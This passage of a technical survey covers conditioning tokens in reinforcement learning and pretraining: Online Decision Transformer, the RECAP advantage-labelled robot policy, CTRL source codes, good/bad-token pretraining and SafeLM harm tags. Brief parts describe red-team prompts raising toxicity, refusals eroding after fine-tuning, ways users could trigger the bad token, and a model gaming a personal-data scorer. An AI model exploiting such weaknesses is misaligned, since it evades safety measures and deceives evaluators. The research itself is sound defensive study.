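An agent that can act in its environment could collect the missing examples itself, as Schmidhuber intended. But *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) reports that the standard model collapses when it gathers its own data. The paper's method, ODT, trains first offline and then online, with a policy that samples its actions. It requires a certain amount of randomness over the whole sequence rather than at every step, so the policy can be precise at critical moments and explore at others. The other main change, described in *OnDeFog* (2026), is that ODT replaces the requested return with the return the agent achieved after each trajectory.

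The offline stage matters a lot. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found no work that trained a Decision Transformer online from scratch, and suggests that the constantly changing data would severely harm it. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* later tried online training from scratch with ODT on a set of small control problems. ODT did worse than simple methods that learn a one-step environment model, and its performance dropped quickly as tasks grew from 20 steps to 100.

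Offline training isn't enough if all the recorded returns are low. In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) explained that the network learns how the action should change when the return token changes, $\partial a/\partial\hat R$, whereas improvement requires learning how the return changes when the action changes, $\partial\hat R/\partial a$. If the agent receives a target of 100 and achieves 5, training on the new trajectory only teaches it how to achieve 5.

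They illustrate this with a single action $a$ between −1 and 1. The reward is $(a+1)^2$ for actions up to 0 and $1-2a$ above that, so the best action is 0, which earns 1. The data contain only actions near −1, which earn about 0, and actions near 1, which earn about −1. ODT never found the peak, because nothing in the data connects a high return with an action near 0. But the reward rises towards 0 from both ends, so a method that estimates its slope can find the peak.

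Yan and colleagues added such an estimate from TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. TD3 trains two critics, networks that predict the return of an action, and bases their training targets on the lower of the two predictions to avoid overestimation. The combined loss for the policy's action $\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mu-a_t\|^2-\alpha\,Q(s_t,\mu)\big],$$

where $Q$ is one critic's prediction and $\alpha$ is now a mixing weight, set to 0.1 during online training. This is the first route again, with a supervised gradient and a reinforcement learning gradient added together.

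Even a weight of 0.1 can move the policy far from the original recorded actions in online training, because the supervised term holds the policy near its data, and the policy's new actions gradually replace the old data. Suppose the critic is exact, the recorded action is −0.9, and we ignore the return token. The combined loss is lowest at about −0.889. Each time the agent collects new data at the minimum and trains again, the distance from −1 is multiplied by $1/0.9$, so the policy reaches the peak at 0 after about 22 rounds. With a fixed dataset, it would stay at about −0.889.

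For the general case, Yan and colleagues use Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound. Very high returns are rare in poor data. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1 trajectory in 100 has a return ten standard deviations above the average, and at most 1 in 400 has one twenty above. The term $1/\alpha$ in the bound, where $\alpha$ is the share of trajectories that achieve the target, therefore grows faster than the target. Yan and colleagues conclude that the achieved return must fall as the target rises. Their conclusion goes further than the bound, which only limits how bad the result can be, so a looser bound permits a worse result without making one inevitable.

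In experiments across several environments, adding the TD3 gradient improved ODT's online training, especially after offline training on low-reward data. The TD3 gradient alone was sometimes effective too. Slowly raising the target return during training didn't solve the problem. TD3's gradient requires actions that can change by small amounts, which tokens can't, so a language model would need a policy gradient such as GRPO's instead.

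### What carries over to text

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. Appending a token always has the same result, so when a model writes a whole answer and a fixed program scores it, $\epsilon$ is zero. Any randomness in how the model samples its tokens belongs to the policy and does no harm. The luck problem then arises only if something outside the model is random:

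- The score may be noisy, as with the customers' star ratings in the opening example.
- A tool may behave unpredictably. A search engine may return different pages on different days, or a program may pass a test only some of the time.
- Another speaker may respond in different ways. Paster and colleagues name conversation as an example of a random task.

A developer can reduce the first kind of luck by collecting several ratings of each answer and labelling it with their average, which is ESPER's method without the clustering. For tool use and conversations, the developer would need to sample several continuations from the same point, which takes much more compute. The developer could instead estimate the average and label each action by whether it did better than that estimate. The robot model π*0.6 is trained this way, with an advantage token as the label.

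Missing knowledge can have the same effect as luck. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and the scorer gives 1 for the right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The score of each reply is fixed, but a model that can't tell which option is right will earn only 0.25 on average by guessing. A policy gradient would therefore favour "I don't know". But a model trained on answers labelled with their scores, then given the token for 1, will tend to guess, because only guesses ever earn 1 on such questions.

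Coverage is easier to get with text. If the labels are "good" and "bad", the developer can set the threshold so that a large share of the data counts as good. Conditioning on an exact score that only a few documents have would give the model much less to learn from. When text receives a single score at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every token, so there are no intermediate rewards to subtract.

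Stitching is harder to assess in language models because long passages of text rarely repeat exactly, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. If good solutions in the data always start well, the model may have no example of recovering from a poor start. The "good" token would then conflict with the text already written, and Decision Transformer's failure at the junction suggests that the model could follow the text rather than the token.

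## Robots trained with an advantage token: the π*0.6 model

A return token records how a whole trajectory turned out, including the effects of luck. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, announced a method whose label instead marks whether a single action did better than usual for its situation. In _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call the method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". They used it to train a two-armed robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

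The policy is a vision-language-action model. It takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "make me an espresso", and outputs a short sequence of movements, at 50 commands a second. It combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with a smaller network that generates the movements.

### One round of RECAP

1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert operator takes over by remote control when something goes wrong and demonstrates a correction.
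2. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the return from each moment. Every step costs 1 and a failure adds a large penalty, so in a successful attempt the return is minus the number of steps left. The network divides the range of returns into 201 bins and learns a probability for each, with the same loss as next-token prediction. Its estimate $V$ is the average over the bins.
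3. The training code computes the advantage of each recorded action by looking 50 steps ahead:
$$A_t=\sum_{k=0}^{49}r_{t+k}+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t),$$
where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$.
4. The code compares the advantage with a threshold and writes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" into the model's context, just before the action.
5. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with supervised losses.

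Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot took 50 steps and shortened the remaining work by 100, so the advantage is 50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve during those 50 steps and the prediction is still 1,000, the advantage is −50.

The policy represents actions both as tokens and as continuous movements, so it has two supervised losses. It uses the ordinary next-token loss for the tokens and flow matching for the continuous movements. In flow matching, the network receives a blend of random noise and a recorded movement and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, with squared error as the loss. To generate a movement, the network starts from noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps.

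When the robot works, its context always contains the positive label. It doesn't need the value function, so the label adds no delay.

Before the first round, Amin and colleagues pretrain both networks in the same way on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, with every label set to positive. Each later round restarts from the pretrained networks and uses all the data for the task so far, which they found helped avoid drift. In a conference version of _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report that a round takes an average of about 200 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor.

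### Choosing the labels

The threshold determines how selective the positive label is. In pretraining, Amin and colleagues set it separately for each task so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive. In later rounds, they usually aimed for 40% of the robot's own attempts. They chose 10% for T-shirts and shorts because the robot already folded these reliably but slowly, and a strict threshold limits the positive label to the actions that make the fastest progress.

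Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever their computed advantage. This assumes that experts correct mistakes well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task. They regard corrections as a way to fix large mistakes, but say the robot has to get faster through its own attempts. They say they chose the threshold and the labelling of corrections because these worked, without systematically testing alternatives.

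During training, the code leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the same network learns two policies, one for actions in general and one for actions with a positive label. Comparing the two makes it possible to strengthen the label's effect after training.

### The improved policy

Let $I$ stand for the positive label and $\pi(a\mid o)$ for the policy that produced the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an action earns the label:

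$$p(I\mid a,o)=p(I\mid o)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid I,o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}.$$

The factor $p(I\mid o)$ is the same for every action. To favour actions that are likely to earn the label, one can multiply the original policy by this probability raised to a power $\beta$, which gives

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid I,o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0$ this is the original policy, and with $\beta=1$ it is the policy conditioned on the positive label. Suppose an action makes up 20% of the data but 40% of the positively labelled data. The policy gives it a probability of 40% at $\beta=1$ and 64% at $\beta=2$. The formula is the KL optimum for the reward $\log p(I\mid a,o)$ with a coefficient of $1/\beta$, so raising this $\beta$ has the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient.

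A flow-matching model can't easily compute the probability of a movement, but it can still approximately sample from this policy. At each step, the code takes the direction predicted without the label and adds $\beta$ times the difference between the predictions with and without the label. Image generators use the same technique, called classifier-free guidance, to follow a prompt more closely.

The guarantee behind RECAP comes from Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, who call their method CFGRL. They prove that if someone multiplies a policy by any non-negative function $f$ that never decreases as the advantage rises, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's. A short calculation shows why. In any situation, the old policy's average advantage is zero, so the new policy's average is

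$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(A)\,A]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(A)]}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(f(A),A)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(A)]}\;\ge\;0.$$

The covariance can't be negative because $f(A)$ and $A$ rise together. This holds in every situation, including those the new policy reaches, so by a classic result the new policy's return can't be lower than the old one's. The proof assumes true advantages and exact sampling, neither of which a real robot has. It also shows only that the policy gets no worse, so reaching the best policy may take many rounds.

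CFGRL had the best or joint best average on 13 of 17 simulated control and manipulation tasks, with every method using the same value function. On one manipulation task, it succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the next best method. It did clearly worse than other methods on some tasks, including a large maze where it reached 75.0% and two others reached 98.3%.

### Why a stricter threshold instead of a larger β

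Frans and colleagues set the threshold at zero and adjusted the exponent after training, so they could try several strengths on a single network. Amin and colleagues mostly set $\beta=1$ and adjusted the threshold, even though each new threshold requires retraining.

One reason is that a large $\beta$ can push movements to the edge of what the model has learned. Suppose the robot's hand speed averages 10 centimetres a second without the label and 11 with it, both with a standard deviation of 2. Under the formula, the average becomes $10+\beta$. At $\beta=2$ it is 12, but at $\beta=10$ it is 20, five standard deviations above the original average. Amin and colleagues saw overly aggressive motions at high settings, and when they used guidance, they kept $\beta$ moderate, such as 1.5 to 2.5. Guidance also doesn't change the part of the model that generates tokens, whereas a stricter threshold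 affects both parts.

The exponent's effect is also hard to predict from the formula alone. If the label depended only on the true advantage, $p(I\mid a,o)$ would be either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power would change nothing. Frans and colleagues point this out and report that a higher exponent still helped. This is probably because advantage estimates contain errors, so similar actions sometimes get different labels and the network learns probabilities between 0 and 1.

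### How much luck remains in the label

The earlier example offered a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If the data come from a policy that picks each half the time, the average return is 3. The gamble's true advantage is $1-3=-2$, so it should never be labeled positive. But if the label depends on the result of each trial, a winning gamble has an apparent advantage of $10-3=7$. Out of 100 trials, the 50 safe choices and 5 winning gambles are labeled positive, so gambles make up 5 of the 55 positive examples.

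| Token supplied | Share of gambles | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 3.00 |
| return of 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| positive, judged by single results | 9.1% | 4.64 |
| positive, judged by true advantage | 0% | 5.00 |

Conditioning on the advantage label, though imperfect, works far better here than conditioning on the highest return. With $\beta=2$, the share of gambles falls from 9.1% to about 1%. Another round also helps, but RECAP keeps its old data, which limits the improvement. If the second dataset were half old trials and half new ones, gambles would still make up about 4% of the positive examples.

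In pretraining, RECAP computes an action's advantage as the outcome of the whole episode minus the predicted value. Using a single outcome adds noise, but Amin and colleagues accept this because the calculation needs only one prediction from the value function, and they found that it worked well with large and varied data.

In later rounds, the 50-step formula removes much of the luck from the labels. It uses what actually happened for 50 steps, about a second, and the predicted value after that. If the result of the gamble is not yet visible by then, the prediction is about 1 whether the gamble later succeeds or fails, and the action gets a negative label either way. If the result is visible within that second, as when an object slips from the gripper, a lucky action still gets a positive label.

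Strict thresholds can make this remaining luck harmful. Suppose a quick fold saves 5 seconds nine times out of ten but ruins the shirt the tenth time, which counts as a loss of 200 seconds. On average, it loses 15.5 seconds compared with a careful fold. If the robot uses each fold half the time and the result is visible immediately, successful quick folds are the best 45% of outcomes. A threshold that accepts only those would teach the robot to fold quickly every time, which is worse than the policy that produced the data. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because the label no longer follows the true advantage.

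The predicted value also has to be accurate. The value function learns from the outcomes of single attempts, which depend partly on luck. That luck averages out only if the function gives similar moments similar values. With a few hundred attempts to train on, a large network could instead memorise how each one ended. To limit this, Amin and colleagues add some images and text from the web to the training data.

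Advantage labels also help with stitching. In the earlier example of journeys through junction B, the correct turn has a positive advantage wherever the journey began. This robot's policy also uses only the current observation, so its inputs don't include the history that misled Decision Transformer.

### Results on laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful attempts per hour. The baseline below is the policy after it had learned from demonstrations of each task but before RECAP's robot trials.

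| Task | Time limit | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | up 50% after two rounds | above 90% after one round |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | more than doubled | failures about halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | about doubled after two rounds | about 90% for folding and for labelling |
| Double espresso | 200 s | more than doubled | above 90%, failures about halved |

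Throughput on boxes fell after the first round, then rose in the second. The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that the robot learned from its own experience, because it used 300 attempts per round and no human corrections. In longer demonstrations, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

Another test targeted a single fault, the robot's frequent folding of a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds, it folded the shirt correctly in 97% of attempts. According to the main text, this improvement came from reinforcement learning without any human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned without them.

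### Comparison with policy gradients and weighted imitation

For the T-shirts and shorts task, Amin and colleagues also used RECAP's data to train policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and a version of PPO. AWR uses no label. It multiplies the imitation loss on each action by $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage and $\tau$ is a temperature. With $\tau=1$, an action with an advantage of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of 0.

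RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower movements, and both alternatives struggled to improve on the policy trained from demonstrations. With unlimited data, AWR would also converge to a policy that the CFGRL guarantee covers, so its weakness is probably the practical one that it gives most of the data very little weight, whereas a model trained with advantage labels also learns from clumsy folds.

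PPO was at a disadvantage in this test. Its probability ratio is hard to compute for a flow-matching model, so Amin and colleagues used an approximation. PPO also works best on fresh samples from the current policy, but this test used a fixed batch from earlier policies. The researchers had to restrict PPO's updates severely to keep training stable. The result is good evidence for conditioning when new data are hard to collect, but it doesn't show how PPO would do with a steady supply of new attempts.

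AWR and PPO also began from a model whose pretraining had no advantage labels, so some of RECAP's lead may come from its pretraining. The comparison covers one task, and the experiments don't include ordinary imitation of the same attempts with no labels or weights. Amin and colleagues did test RECAP without the robot's own attempts, and it performed worse on this task.

### Follow-up work in 2026

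*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison that is missing for RECAP. Its value token is a number from 0 to 1. Successful attempts and corrections get 1, and the mistakes that made a correction necessary get 0. In an attempt that fails altogether, the label is the estimated progress multiplied by $(1-t/T)^3$, where $t/T$ is the fraction of the attempt that has passed. For example, an action halfway through with an estimated progress of 0.8 gets 0.1. The multiplier is close to 1 early in the attempt, so the model can still learn from a good start.

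Two towel-folding policies were trained on identical data, one with the value token and one without. The policy without the token succeeded in 20% of attempts and the policy with it in 70%, whether or not a person disturbed the robot. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the difference is large. In a separate test, the policy trained with the token succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts when given the high value and 14 of 30 when given the low one, so the token controlled behaviour less than the first comparison suggests.

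Liufu and colleagues also compared their method, RePO-VLA, with an open-source reproduction of RECAP on pouring water and folding a towel. RECAP averaged 75% success without disturbances and 60% with them, while RePO-VLA averaged 70% and 65%. Each five-point gap equals one attempt out of 20. They caution that neither method dominates. The test covered only RECAP's training on fixed data, without its repeated rounds. The training data also differed, with RECAP's coming from ordinary attempts with few severe failures, while Liufu and colleagues deliberately caused failures and recorded the recoveries.

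Other projects changed the label or the guidance. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) gives the robot's own actions a positive label or no label, never a negative one. It generates one complete movement with the label and one without, starting from the same noise, and combines them at the end instead of at every step of generation. *ALIGN* (2026) describes another robot model, χ0, whose labels come from a network that predicts the advantage by comparing pairs. *CFG-Policy* (2026) uses guidance to combine two policies and reinforcement learning to improve one of them through new interaction, whereas CFGRL learns its guidance from fixed data.

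RECAP has no special method for exploration. It can only label actions that the robot or an operator has tried, so new solutions depend on random variation and human help. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) add a second kind of control token to guide exploration. They group demonstrations by how the robot moved and give each group a token, then supply different tokens during practice so that the robot tries different approaches. A small network learns which token to use at the start of each task.

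Kong and colleagues tested this on four real tasks with Evo-RL, a training loop similar to RECAP, allowing only 20 practice attempts per task in each round. In familiar conditions, the success rate was on average 6.25 percentage points higher than with Evo-RL alone, or about one more success in each 20-attempt test. On unfamiliar clothes, it rose from 70% to 90%.

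## Pretraining with good and bad tokens

RECAP's label marks an action as better than usual. A language model can learn from similar labels throughout pretraining, because the next-token loss applies to a label in the same way as to any other part of the text. CTRL, an early large model, used labels for where a text came from. Later projects labelled text by how good or harmful it was.

### Source codes in CTRL

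Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code $c$ for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 sections of the forum Reddit. The loss is the usual one with the code in the context:

$$L=-\sum_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},c).$$

The code changes how the model continues the same prompt. With the horror code, the model continues "A knife" as a frightening scene, and with the reviews code it continues it as a customer's praise for a kitchen tool. A user can add a second code, such as a rating after the reviews code. With a rating of 5 the model praised a hair product, and with a rating of 1 it complained about a flimsy case. Many web pages in the training data began with their address, so users can also make up addresses as codes. Three invented addresses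 for a news story about a US president meeting the British prime minister differed only in the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush for 2007, Barack Obama for 2014 and Donald Trump for 2018.

Such codes take almost no effort to collect, because the source usually comes with the text. But a user can ask only for properties that the codes cover. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counted around 50 codes in CTRL. It compared its own method with CTRL on seven topics and found matching codes for all except the military and space.

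Keskar and colleagues also used the model to rank the sources $c$ most likely to have produced a sentence $x$, applying Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)\propto p(x\mid c)\,p(c)$. For "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean", the top three were forums about fitness, weight loss and the keto diet. They warn that this ranking doesn't test whether a claim is true, because the model learns only which claims go with which sources. A developer who wants true or polite text therefore needs labels for truth or politeness.

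### Good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text by quality. They divided each document into segments, which were sentences of prose or lines of code, and ran an automatic scorer over every segment. If the score $R(x^i)$ of segment $x^i$ was at least a threshold $t$, they put a good token before the segment, and otherwise a bad token. They then trained a model from scratch to maximise

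$$\log\pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots,c^n,x^n),$$

where $c^i$ is the control token for segment $i$. At generation, they supplied the good token.

Labelling segments worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. If a forum page has 40 sentences and one is an insult, a single label for the page is wrong either for the insult or for the other 39 sentences.

They tested the method on three tasks:

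| Task | Scorer | Penalty | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments | probability that the sentence is toxic | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection |
| Personal data | Scrubadub, which finds names, addresses, card numbers and similar items | items found per character | documents from the Pile |
| Python style | pycodestyle, which checks code against the PEP 8 style guide | violations per character | 1.5 million Python files |

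The score $R$ is the negative of the penalty. For personal data and Python style, the threshold was zero, so a single detected item or violation made a segment bad. For toxicity, a sentence apparently counted as good only if its toxicity probability was at most 0.00056. The researchers have said they tended to choose cautious thresholds, marking only about the safest 5% of sentences as good. Much of the text after a bad token was therefore harmless.

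Every model had the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is roughly compute-optimal for a model of this size.

### Other ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with standard pretraining and with four other objectives that use the scores.

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Standard | $\sum_i\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})$ |
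| Filtering | the same sum, but only over documents whose average score is above $t$ |
| Unlikelihood | $\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)>t}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})+\alpha\sum_{i:\,R(x^i)\le t}\sum_j\log\big(1-\pi(x^i_j\mid\text{context})\big)$ |
| Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | $\sum_i e^{R(x^i)/\beta}\log\pi(x^i\mid x^{<i})$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | $\sum_i\sum_j e^{(R(x^i)-V(x^i_j))/\beta}\log\pi(x^i_j\mid\text{context})$, plus a loss that trains $V$ |

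Here $x^i_j$ is token $j$ of segment $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that the developer chooses.

Filtering discards text, so a model with a fixed token budget has to train on the remaining documents several times. The researchers kept roughly the best quarter of the documents and trained the model on them about four times.

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad segment, including words that have nothing to do with the fault. Suppose one word always follows a certain phrase, but half of the phrase's occurrences are in bad segments. With $\alpha=1$, the value used for toxicity and personal data, the model maximizes the objective by giving that word a probability of 50% instead of the correct 100%.

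RWR keeps all the text but gives bad segments less weight. The ideal model produces a segment $y$ with probability proportional to $p(y)e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the same distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty converges to. For toxicity, $R$ runs from −1 to 0 and the chosen $\beta$ was 1, so a sentence that is certainly toxic still has 37% of the weight of a harmless one. If such sentences make up 1% of the data, they make up about 0.4% of the ideal model's output. A smaller $\beta$ would suppress them more.

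π*0.6 also tested AWR, which subtracts the expected score $V$ from the actual score. A mildly rude sentence may then get more weight in a hostile argument than in a cooking article.

### Results of the comparison

The researchers generated 4,096 samples from each model and ran the scorers on them. They used no prompt, except the good token for the model trained conditionally. On toxicity, the standard model's average penalty was 0.0141 and the conditional model's was 0.0011, almost 13 times lower. The conditional model's penalty is still about twice the apparent threshold for a good sentence, so the model probably doesn't reproduce the good part of the data exactly. The comparison with the threshold is rough, because the classifier scored training text one sentence at a time but scored each sample as a whole.

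To check for lost abilities, they measured $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{GPT-3}}\,\|\,\pi)$, each model's divergence from GPT-3, averaged over text GPT-3 generated. For code, they used Codex, a related model, instead. Conditional training was the only method for which, in all three tasks, no other method had both a lower penalty and a lower divergence. Filtering had a lower penalty than conditional training on Python style, but on Python style and personal data it produced the models that diverged most from GPT-3 or Codex. RWR and AWR lowered the penalties only slightly.

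Measuring divergence from GPT-3 favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so the researchers also fine-tuned their models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives average scores.

| Pretraining | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
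| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

On toxicity, RWR scores not far above a network with no pretraining, which scores 53.4. The main cause may be batch size rather than the weighting. In the toxicity runs, RWR and AWR used batches of 1,024, while the other methods used 64, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of tokens. In the personal data runs, every method used batches of 64, and RWR and AWR did much better.

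Conditional training also slightly outperformed standard training at predicting the last word of a passage. It did less well on HumanEval, which tests whether programs work rather than whether they follow a style guide. Filtering, RWR and AWR all matched or beat conditional training on this test, and only filtering caught up with standard training when the models had 100 attempts.

The conditional models' vocabulary was somewhat less varied across samples than the standard models', but they repeated themselves about as little within a sample. Unlikelihood, RWR and AWR had normal variety but slightly more repetition. None of the methods caused a collapse. This fits the theory, since a model that reproduces the good sentences keeps their variety, but those sentences are a narrower set than the whole corpus.

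The researchers then tested the models on hostile prompts. InstructGPT wrote these over ten rounds, imitating the ones that had produced the worst output so far. On toxicity and personal data, the conditional models ended with penalties up to ten times lower than the standard models. Unlikelihood training gave the most robust model on toxicity and the least robust on personal data. Penalties rose for every method without levelling off, so a more persistent attacker would probably have done more damage.

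### Tokens from the start or only at the end

Adding the tokens during fine-tuning would take much less work than labelling a whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues took standard models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and trained them on the remaining data with each of the feedback objectives. Conditional pretraining from the start gave lower penalties in all three tasks. On personal data, its penalty was 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for feedback in the last half of training and 0.0023 for feedback in the last tenth. Ten rounds of hostile prompts raised the conditionally pretrained model's penalty to the level that a fine-tuned model reached after one round.

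The paper concludes that it is better to learn good behaviour from the outset than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. But the models that got feedback late also got less of it, because they trained on only half or a tenth as much labelled text. Introducing control tokens to a trained model also made its performance drop for about the first 100 million tokens, which is a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. The experiment therefore supports using more feedback, but it doesn't show whether the same amount of feedback works better early than late.

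The paper also doesn't compare conditional pretraining with RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) treats both conditional pretraining and RLHF as ways of conditioning a language model on human preferences, and regards methods such as conditional pretraining as complementary to RLHF.

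### Why keep the bad text?

Conditional training can beat filtering because the model still learns language and facts from bad text, such as the rude replies in the opening example, while the labels let it tell bad text from good. Filtering also leaves less data. If only 5% of sentences count as good, a model trained on just those would have to see each one 20 times to use the same token budget. With labels, the model learns what the good token means from the good sentences, and training on the other 95% improves the parameters that both kinds of text share. The model also practises writing a good sentence after a bad one, as when a moderator replies politely to an insult, which may help with hostile prompts.

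*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives some support for keeping low-quality text even without labels. Models trained on raw web text eventually reached a lower loss than models trained on any filtered version, and this happened earlier for larger models. This suggests that large models lose more from filtering than small ones. The filters selected for general quality, so the result provides little evidence about toxicity.

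Filtering is the better choice if a model should be unable to do something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents, and it harmed other abilities less. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models it made training 7,000 times less compute-efficient at producing medical ability. Marking text with a bad token doesn't remove the ability in this way, because the conditional model has learned the bad text as well as it can.

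### Blocking the bad token, and other limits

When Korbak and colleagues supplied the bad token instead of the good one, their models tended to write toxic text. A conditional model can also write the bad token by itself, because it learned to predict control tokens along with the words. To prevent this in the toxicity and personal-data tests, they supplied one good token at the start and set the probability of both tokens to zero after that. For Python, they blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each line, and deleted the good tokens afterwards.

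Blocking the token stops the model from writing it, but a user can still type it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also strip the token from users' input. A company that publishes the weights could first delete the token's learned representation, though users might be able to recover the behaviour with a little fine-tuning.

A smaller problem is that a conditional model rarely sees text without control tokens in training, so it predicts ordinary documents less well. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the match with GPT-3 and barely raised the penalty.

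A more serious weakness is that the same scorers were used to label the training text and evaluate the results. If Detoxify misses politely worded contempt, the model learns to treat it as good and the evaluation misses it too. The personal-data scorer counts every name of a person, place or organisation it recognises, so a model could improve its score by avoiding names that aren't personal data, such as Paris or the United Nations.

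Labelling also takes compute. Detoxify uses a 124-million-parameter network, the same size as the models in the experiment. Running a network takes about a third as much compute as training it on the same text, so labelling added roughly a third to the compute for a run. For a model 100 times as large, the same classifier would add only about 0.3%, and the labels can be reused in many runs. A subtler property than toxicity would need a larger classifier.

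All of these results come from models that were small even in 2023. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 as an early sign that the idea works at a larger scale. Google used control tokens in only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data and still got good results on toxicity.

### Harmfulness tags in SafeLM

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined labels with filtering and rewriting in a model called SafeLM. It has 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Korbak's models. Two classifiers gave each text a harm score from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted. The researchers then changed the pretraining data in several ways:

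- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the sensitive subject and its context. The rewritten set came to about 100 billion tokens.
- Texts with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- Other synthetic texts presented the same lessons as educational web pages.
- In passages with unsafe content, they inserted a harmfulness tag at random positions, equal to 5% of the sequence length.

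SafeLM has a bad token, the harmfulness tag, but no good one. Its Safe Beam Search uses the tag to filter text during generation. The model extends several candidate texts at once, and at each step it computes how probable the tag would be as the next token after each candidate. The search discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most likely of the rest. In effect, the model serves as its own harm classifier, much as CTRL could identify a text's source. But because the search always discards half the candidates, it keeps some even when all are harmful and so also drops harmless ones when none are harmful.

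To test the changes, Maini and colleagues trained each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. GSM8K contains nothing harmful, but fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning, along with average scores on nine standard benchmarks.

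| Pretraining data | Attack success | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only texts with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten texts added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Full method, with harmfulness tags | 8.4% | – |

Before the GSM8K step, the model trained on raw text and the model trained on the safety data both refused nearly every harmful request. Based on Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity, a likely reason they differed afterwards is that safer pretraining leaves a model with less bad behaviour to return to.

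The second row is evidence against strict filtering. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text has not learned how to respond to it. The classifier's quality also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested as a scorer and rejected, gave a harm score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses because it mentioned radiation from the sun. A filter would delete that article, but tagging would keep it with a wrong label.

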